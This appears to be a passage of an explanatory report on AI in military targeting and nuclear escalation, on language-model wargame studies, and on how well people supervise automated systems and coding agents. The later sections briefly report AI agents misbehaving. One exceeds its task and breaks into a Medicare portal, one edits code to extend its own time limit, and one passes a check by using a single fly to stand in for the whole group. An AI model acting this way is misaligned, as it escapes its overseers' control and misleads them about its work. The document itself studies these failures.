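Whether people get that extra time depends on how many more targets their commanders ask them to approve:

**review time per target = reviewers × hours each works ÷ number of targets**

In a hypothetical case, 20 officers each review targets for 12 hours, which gives them 240 hours in total. They can spend almost two and a half hours on each target if there are 100, but only about 14 minutes if there are 1,000. Fourteen minutes may be enough to check a missile launcher in an open field, but not a building whose use may have changed since the last check. The public figures for Iran give the number of targets but not how long people spent on each.

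Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, fears that trusting the machine too much could make approval "a mere formality". Cooper's assurance would still be accurate, because a human would make every final decision.

The required approval may be changing. According to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on SoftwareSeni's company blog that relays a Bloomberg report, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 under which commanders monitor strikes that AI initiates instead of initiating strikes themselves. They could still veto a strike, but might have only seconds to do so. The Pentagon hasn't released the text, so outsiders can't tell how widely the doctrine applies. If the account is right, the doctrine moves people from in the loop to on the loop, which is hard to reconcile with what Cooper said a month earlier.

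### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It enforced these limits through its contract terms and safeguards in the models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026). When the two sides renegotiated, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

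On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to supply the company's models for fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, he argues that current models are too unreliable for this use and would endanger both soldiers and civilians (Amodei, 2026). He supports partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and accepts that full autonomy "may prove critical" to national defence later.

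The Pentagon is reasonably concerned about depending on a supplier's permission. Nichols points out that a unit could lose a model in a dispute with its vendor before an enemy acts. Amodei's reply is essentially that a use can be lawful before the technology is safe enough for it. His narrow limit would have kept Claude out of weapons that choose their own targets, but it didn't stop the military from using Claude in Maven, where the danger is a person approving strikes too readily.

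The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. On 1 May, seven other companies signed agreements to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, as Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*.

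Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation. According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), the ruling lets the Pentagon stop buying Claude but not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat Claude's continued use in its systems as a national-security risk.

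On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

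## Could AI systems escalate a crisis before leaders can stop it?

Commanders can slow down a campaign that only they are running, but they have less control over a fight in which each side's machines respond to the other's, because ending it takes both sides. No known war has started from machines responding to each other. Researchers have studied the danger through wargames, simulations with language models and Cold War false alarms.

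### The argument for accidental war

Escalation is a step that raises the intensity or scope of a conflict. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argued that autonomous weapons would make unwanted escalation more likely. Paul Scharre, a US defence analyst, made a similar case in his 2018 book *Army of None*. They fear what CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls a "flash war", a name that recalls the market crash of 2010. The argument runs as follows:

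1. Each side automates its response to an attack, because it fears losing to a faster enemy.
2. Each side's system treats the other's reaction as hostile and responds to it.
3. The responses come faster than leaders can consult their staff or each other.
4. Neither side can test the two systems together beforehand, so nobody knows how they will interact.
5. Therefore, a mistake or a minor clash could grow into a war that neither government chose.

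Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat mistakes a flare for a missile launch and fires. The other side's boats fire back, and the first side's drones join in. If each response takes five seconds and an officer needs five minutes to get a minister on the phone, the two sides will make 60 responses between them before the minister can intervene.

The fourth premise is the strongest. Rivals keep their military software secret, so each can test its own system only against a guess at the other's. The third premise holds for cyberattacks and missile defence but not for all military operations, since ships and armies can take days to get into position.

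The first premise is the weakest. An exchange can escalate out of control only if both sides have let machines go beyond the attack they are answering. Many warships have guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, but these guns stop firing when the missiles stop coming. Commanders also have a selfish reason to keep people involved, because autonomous weapons could start destroying their own side's forces faster than anyone could intervene.

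Competition could still make the first premise true. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. But he conceded that a rival might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

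### RAND's wargame

RAND, a US research institute, explored the problem in a wargame set in a future East Asia. China dominated the region, while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counterbalance it. Every side had AI and autonomous forces. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the main moves.

| Move | What followed |
|---|---|
| A US cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI support system. | The effect is small, because the carrier is not very modern. |
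| Japan and the United States hold an exercise with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings. | China only watches. |
| On its AI's instructions, China blockades one Japanese port with one destroyer. | The US side can't see the point, and the blockade fails. |
| China begins unrestricted submarine operations and sinks an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. | Japan and the United States send forces to hunt the submarines. |
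| China shoots down uncrewed submarine-hunting aircraft. | Japan and the United States sink a crewed Chinese submarine, which causes the first deaths. |
| China fires missiles at the Japanese and US fleets. | The fleets suffer casualties and withdraw, and China declares victory. |

According to RAND's summary, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a report on a wargame involving autonomous systems, concludes that the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Wong, who led the study, recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths in the game "really raised the temperature".

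The sequence of moves is better evidence of misunderstanding than of speed. The US side couldn't interpret a blockade that an AI had designed, and China may have considered uncrewed craft a low-risk target. Japan and the United States then decided to sink a submarine with people on board, and nothing in the account suggests that they lacked time to think. This was a single game with imaginary machines, and other players might have made different choices.

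The game did reveal a motive for automation that the five-step argument leaves out. Players switched their forces to more autonomous settings to show resolve. A threat is more believable if the person making it can no longer call it off, so a leader might give up control on purpose.

RAND also compared ways of dividing decisions and fighting between people and machines. It considered escalation least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, because the decision-makers could pause and enemy attacks would kill fewer people. It considered escalation most likely when machines made the decisions and people were exposed to attack. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement, but it left them reacting to China's moves.

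### The first tests with language models

Language models later let researchers run many games with real AI systems. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models direct eight invented nations. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases an arms race ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave language models and 107 national-security experts the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers. The options did not include nuclear weapons.

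Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models. Every model attacked civilian objects in some of the simulations. On a scale made for the study, the average civilian harm that the models accepted rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it. Llama 3.1 chose about 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 chose 0.9.

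### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study so far. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do (its signal), and separately chose what to do (its action). The opponent saw both only after the turn. This design let Payne measure bluffing, because a model could signal restraint and still attack.

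The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw a description of each option but not the severity score Payne had given it. Claude did roughly what it had announced on 72% of turns, GPT-5.2 on 75%, and Gemini on 50%. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when little was at stake, but were usually more aggressive than its signals when the stakes were higher.

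| Model | Games in which it reached nuclear use or a higher level | Games in which it reached a threat to destroy cities or a higher level | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). This figure may be slightly too high because it also counts every option listed above the first nuclear strike, and two of those are only threats. Payne notes three cases in which a model threatened an enemy's cities before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

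In about 650 choices, the models never used any of the eight options for making a concession, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Their mildest choice was to return their forces to where they had started, which they did 45 times. Opponents lowered their own level of escalation after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

Three games reached all-out nuclear war, but a model chose it in only one of them. Gemini did so by the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side believed the other was about to strike. In the other two games, the war resulted from a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with a more severe one, and only the side whose action was replaced would know it was an accident. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 ordered several strikes "strictly limited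 to military targets", and the rule turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

Deadlines seemed to matter as much as the choice of model. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained. Its escalation typically peaked at moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, its escalation typically peaked close to a final warning before a strike on cities, and it won six of eight. The deadline games also used different scenarios, some of which threatened the state's survival, so Payne can't say how much of the change came from the deadline itself.

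### Asking the same question again

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on single multiple-choice questions. Its 151 scenarios covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as crises. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

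In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Recommendations for a nuclear strike made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended one.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers added two sentences to some questions. One said the country's survival was at stake, and the other mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear responses rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It didn't change significantly for the other five models.

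Changing the country had a larger effect. Across all models, the nuclear share was 31% when the model advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy rather than bias, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

The models also gave inconsistent answers when only the order of the options changed. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the crisis questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once, which an adviser who asked only once would not see.

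A rate below 2% looks much safer than Payne's 95%, but the first counts answers and the second counts games. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, the chance of at least one nuclear strike in a game would be:

**1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47**

Nearly half the games would involve the use of nuclear weapons. For that share to reach 95%, the chance at each choice would have to be about 9%. So Payne's models still seem to have been several times more likely to use nuclear weapons at each choice, but much of the gap comes from how the two studies count nuclear use. Leaders in a real crisis also make a series of decisions, and a small risk at each one adds up.

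### Do the simulations invite escalation?

A language model can play almost any part, and its training data includes a great deal of Cold War strategy and fiction. Payne described one side's leader as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, so the model playing him may have been acting as described. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever side it played. This shows that the models differ, but not how they would behave without an assigned character.

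The scoring is a more serious problem. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. A concession therefore lost ground and earned nothing. The models could see the results of past turns, so they could have learned this. Payne calls the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but the rules explain much of it. Some of the prompts also encouraged escalation. The one for the first-strike scenario said that failing to act first meant certain destruction.

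Other simulations suggest that the setting matters. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four exercises, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. Each exercise offered a short menu of economic, security and political actions. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time, and most of their explanations stressed cooperation and stability.

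Even so, every model chose more severe actions in the second round, and agreement with the students fell to between 16% and 33%. The students also chose more severe actions, so part of the models' increase in severity was probably a reasonable response to a worsening situation. But a reviewer who read only the models' explanations would have had little warning of that increase. GPT-5.2's references to strictly limited strikes were similarly reassuring.

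Payne's results are therefore useful as evidence of what can change a model's behaviour, but it would be a mistake to treat his percentages as a forecast. A model that looks restrained in an ordinary test may behave very differently when its prompt sets a deadline and describes its country as about to fall. Real crises involve both pressures, and officials using a model would probably describe them in the prompt. Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested, so anyone who wanted to rely on one would need to run new tests.

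### Advice without launch authority

No state is known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of launch decisions. Even Perimeter, a Soviet system from the Cold War, apparently left the last step to people. Accounts conflict, but most suggest that if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders.

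AI can influence a decision to use nuclear weapons without having launch authority. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) pointed out that a system with no connection to the launchers could still advise people on escalation. Software already ranks targets and drafts options for US commanders. In a crisis, it could determine which reports a leader sees first, describe an enemy's move as preparation for an attack, or leave a concession off the list of choices. The leader would still make the decision, but with worse information.

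*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a less direct danger. If AI speeds up conventional war, a government may fear losing before it can make a considered decision about its nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch as soon as it detects an attack, or authorize commanders in advance to launch. People would still be in charge, but the faster pace of war would leave them less time to think.

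There is little direct evidence of how much AI advice would sway a leader. Payne had models play the leaders. Jensen and colleagues recorded models' recommendations without giving them to anyone, and they list the effect on people's decisions as a question for future research.

### What Stanislav Petrov's doubt contributed

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on a screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was monitoring a satellite system designed to detect American missiles. The system soon reported five. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it had malfunctioned. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

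Petrov doubted the warning because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and knew that the system was new. Ground radar also detected no missiles. Delay helped because it gave him time to see whether other evidence of an attack would appear. Missiles fired from the United States would have taken up to half an hour to arrive, so he had a few minutes to spare.

People are usually right to doubt such an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm every ten years, and a real attack comes once in a thousand years. Over a thousand years, 100 of the 101 alarms would be false. An alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis, when an attack is more likely. US-Soviet relations were very tense at the time of the September 1983 alarm, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

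This case is good evidence that a warning system can fail and that a person can catch the failure. It can't prove that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, because he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. It also doesn't show that people are generally better judges than machines. Another officer might have reported the alarm as real, and a program that required confirmation from radar would have waited just as Petrov did. We also know about 1983 only because it ended well, since few people would have been left to study a case in which an officer wrongly dismissed a real attack.

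Petrov's job also existed because the system was designed to put a person between the alarm and the people who could respond to it. Horowitz warns that a state that trusted AI completely might remove that person. It might also keep the officer but teach them to trust the machine, and they might then pass the alarm on without questioning it.

### Could machines calm a crisis?

Horowitz gives the clearest version of the opposite claim, that AI would make accidental war less likely. If software recognised a missile launch faster, leaders would have more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need 10 of them to assess the warning, which leaves leaders 20. Software that did the analysis in two minutes would give them 28. Software might also catch some of the mistakes that tired or frightened people make.

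The extra time helps only if leaders use it to check the warning, and they could instead launch sooner. The software would also have to be reliable, which is hard to establish because there are almost no real nuclear attacks to train it on. Developers would have to use simulated attacks, and an enemy might find ways to fool the software.

AI agents might also negotiate an end to a crisis faster than diplomats. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) offers some support for this. Agents running on four models played a game of up to ten rounds in which each could attack or do nothing. An agent did best by attacking an opponent who did nothing and worst by doing nothing while being attacked, but both did better if neither attacked than if both did. The study ran 80 games under each set of conditions.

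| Conditions | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, but the agents could send messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% |
| Two agents who knew that there were ten rounds | 100% |

Being able to send messages cut the share of wars by about a third. But the agents could read each other's messages only from the second round, and nearly all of the wars in the two-agent games with an unknown end began in the first. So the improvement must have come mostly from agents knowing they would be able to talk, and hardly at all from what they told each other. In Payne's games, both sides announced their intentions every turn, but this didn't prevent escalation. Claude's early honesty may even have made its later bluffs more effective.

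RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially signals meant to calm things down. A commander may pull a ship back to ease tensions, but the opponent's program may record only that the ship has moved. Two governments could agree in advance on a signal that both systems would recognise, but an enemy could send it as a trick.

Uncrewed forces may calm a crisis because destroying them kills nobody. In June 2019, Iran shot down a US surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. RAND's wargame followed the same logic at first, but it also showed how attacks on uncrewed forces can lead to escalation. China shot down uncrewed aircraft more readily than it might have shot at people, and the other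 side eventually responded by sinking a crewed submarine.

Some precautions don't require an opponent's cooperation. Breaking Defense reports on a tabletop game about collisions between uncrewed ships and aircraft, run by two US research organisations, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for these craft even if China rejected them, or agreed to them and then broke them.

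How secure a state feels may determine whether it uses AI to gain time or to react sooner. Horowitz expects a state to take fewer risks with AI if it is confident that it would have enough nuclear weapons left after an attack to strike back. Such a state can wait and check a warning. A state that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes of an attack, as North Korea or Pakistan might, has more reason to automate its response.

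## How well do people supervise fast automated systems?

Stanislav Petrov doubted his alarm partly because the satellite system was new. But most people who supervise a machine have watched it work correctly many times, and they usually have other things to do. Experiments, accident inquiries and data on AI agents suggest that people in this position miss many faults, even when they can stop the machine.

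### Attention fades when faults are rare

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people follow a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more of these longer jumps after the first half-hour.

People seem to review an AI agent's permission requests less carefully as the requests accumulate. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session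 and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fading attention explains only part of this result, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on. They worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own files, so they had less reason to read closely than a programmer at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the study when it replaced most permission requests with an automated check.

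### People defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from features such as wing and tail shape whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

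People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after getting advice from an AI an estimated 20% of the time. The estimate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people too trusting, but these figures show only how often people relied on the advice, not how often it was wrong.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who did the same task in the earlier experiment. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the public switched to its answer an estimated 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%. The paper also gives lower figures, 9.0% and 3.9%, which count rounds with correct advice in the total.

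Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, though they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have little reason not to take advice. But the gap between the groups remained after an adjustment for practice scores.

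People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups in their study rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that this was much more common than following wrong advice. That figure is probably too high, because the count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The public's 1,592 trials are about as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice would produce (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 1,560).

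Neither experiment recreates months of work with a machine that is nearly always right. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The remaining faults in a more reliable machine can therefore be harder to catch.

### Skill declines without practice

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. A machine takes over the routine work and leaves people the unusual cases, which need the most skill, but people build that skill by doing the routine work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents. A programmer who stops writing code may become worse at judging an agent's code, and a beginner may never learn to judge it.

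Some of the best figures come from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something other than the introduction of AI may have caused the drop.

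Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. This is poor evidence of declining skill, because the chatbot users may have been doing less of the work when they were measured. Nobody has followed people who oversee AI agents long enough to measure how their skills change.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Patriot is a US air-defence system with a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and hit a British Tornado jet descending towards its base, killing both people on board.

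The account comes from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which describes the battery as "operating autonomously", meaning that it was working apart from its headquarters. People launched the missile, following the rules for self-defence.

Patriot's software recognised missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles used worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent fit those criteria. The crew lacked several things that could have helped them correct the mistake.

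| What could have identified the Tornado | Why the crew didn't have it |
|---|---|
| A reply to the encrypted "friend or foe" signal | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave its crew no warning |
| A reply to the unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used | The battery didn't have the codes for it |
| A wider picture of the aircraft nearby | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
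| A change in the Tornado's flight path | The crew fired too soon to see it |

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, without focusing on false alarms. This training partly explains why the crew deferred to the system. Deferring was also reasonable given what they could see, since waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. They were able to hold fire, but didn't have enough information or time to know that they should.

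On 2 April, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile near Karbala, and the pilot died. According to a press account of the US military's findings in the AI Incident Database, the battery had notified an air-defence coordination centre, which also labelled the jet's path as a missile track, so involving more people didn't correct the error.

Patriots apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles during the invasion, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. They also shot down two friendly jets, so 2 of the 11 targets they hit, or 18%, were friendly. This matches the share of engagements that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. In a third incident, a battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, and the fighter bombed the battery's radar.

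The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The board called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

### What users of AI agents do

Users of coding agents get far more requests than a Patriot crew does, and most of the requests are harmless. The table combines the August figures on Claude Code with those in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026).

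| What users do | Share |
|---|---|
| Approve a request to run a command or take another action | 97% of requests |
| Reject a plan that the agent proposes | 39% of plans |
| Start with permission requests switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |
| Approve everything automatically, as newer users | About 20% of sessions |
| Approve everything automatically, after 750 sessions | Over 40% of sessions |
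| Interrupt the agent, after about 10 sessions | 5% of turns |
| Interrupt the agent, as more experienced users | About 9% of turns |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts and gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Nearly all of the requests may deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve them without reading them. The test with the dangerous command is better evidence. People are much more willing to reject plans, perhaps because they see fewer of them and a plan covers choices they care about. But someone who rejects a plan may just prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that people would notice a dangerous step.

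Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still supervising, by letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks that need more help. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The figures don't measure how often users stopped a harmful action.

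Supervision also seems to decrease as tasks get harder. In agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, humans had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. An AI made these estimates, and it tended to report human involvement where there was none.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Mitchell et al., 2026) describes two shortcuts that experienced developers rely on to cope with this work. They treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and they assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they wouldn't reveal that an agent had departed from its plan in a way the tests didn't cover.

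### The fly that stood in for the others

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that was testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group.

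The agent produced a tidy file with numbers close enough to the right answer to pass. When the researchers checked its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent all of them. The result was close only because that fly happened to move at about the average speed, and a less typical fly would have led to a wrong answer. A reviewer who checked only the result would have approved the method.

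Reading everything an agent did can take far longer than checking its answer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents worked out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. They exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

A well-chosen check can be much quicker. In another task, an agent had to classify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was moving. The lead researcher looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong. The plot wouldn't reveal every error, though. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooked this could shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looked normal.

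These cases come from one laboratory that was looking for failures, so they aren't evidence of how common such failures are. But they show that expertise matters, because only someone who knew how flies walk would have known what to look for.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that it does. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can test every sequence of actions an agent might take, and checking only its output misses errors, so people have to supervise it while it works.
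2. The user has to do this alongside their own job, with more information than they can read and frequent requests for approval.
3. They start to approve by habit, while relying on the agent gives them less practice at critical thinking and at the task itself.
4. Developers may treat these approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them. Agents then learn to produce confident, simple summaries that people approve easily.
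5. Oversight therefore wears down the abilities it depends on, unless developers and employers deliberately protect them.

There is good evidence for the second step and for approval by habit. The evidence on lost skill mostly concerns people using AI for their own work. Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth step as a potential problem but don't document a case of it.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, often through many steps while the person tries to keep up. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. The cadets' results suggest that training may reduce automation bias, though each cadet made only ten decisions and nobody tested them at the end of a long shift.

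Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. But measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that managers could misuse the results. People may also dislike tools that make them think harder before approving something.

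### Three positions on the human role

People who accept these limits still disagree about what role humans should have. Some would not build fully autonomous agents. Others would have people approve only irreversible actions, or set goals and constraints beforehand and audit the results. The table shows which of the four conditions of oversight each position keeps.

| Position | Information | Understanding | Time | Power |
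|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build no fully autonomous agents | Possible, but not guaranteed | Possible, but not guaranteed | Depends on whether the agent waits | Kept |
| Approve only irreversible acts | Before those acts | Only if the request explains enough | The agent waits before those acts | Kept for those acts |
| Set limits, then audit | Mostly afterwards | Mostly afterwards | Before the run, but not during it | Kept through the limits |

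An earlier paper by Mitchell and other colleagues, which Anthropic cites, argues against building fully autonomous agents because risk grows with autonomy. OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal supports this position, since nobody was watching when the agent exceeded its task. Requiring a person guarantees that someone can intervene, but not that they will know when to. The Patriot crew and Anthropic's testers could all have refused, but most of the testers didn't. The requirement can also lead to deaths or lost data when a delay of seconds matters, as in missile defence.

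**Approving only irreversible acts** would leave people with far fewer requests. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents are irreversible. At that rate, the invented organisation whose 200 agents take 12,000 actions an hour would have 96 to review each hour. At 30 seconds each, one person could review them in 48 minutes, while reviewing every action would take 100 people. Anthropic, which sells agents, also argues that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

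The 0.8% is an AI's estimate, and nearly half of the actions came from software development, where people can undo many mistakes. An agent that sends emails or makes payments would need approval more often. A reversible mistake can also become permanent if nobody notices it in time. Fewer approval requests don't guarantee better decisions, either. The Patriot crew approved an irreversible missile launch with only the machine's classification to go on.

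Some people accept that nobody can follow a fast agent while it runs, and propose **setting limits beforehand and auditing afterwards**. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) expect human authority over military AI to shift towards design and authorisation. They warn that this would also spread responsibility across designers, commanders and operators, making it less clear who is to blame. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) favours keeping coding agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. He accepts that Anthropic's automated check, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its test, is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he worries more about prompt injection than about accidents, and he notes that the strongest models are very good at getting through firewalls when their instructions appear to come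 from a credible source.

The fruit-fly case shows what an audit can find when experts have time to do one. But an audit can't undo permanent harm, and it may come late. OpenAI may have taken as long as 54 days to find the Medicare break-in. Limits work only if the agent can't change them. Passi and Singh describe a research agent from Sakana AI that reached a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

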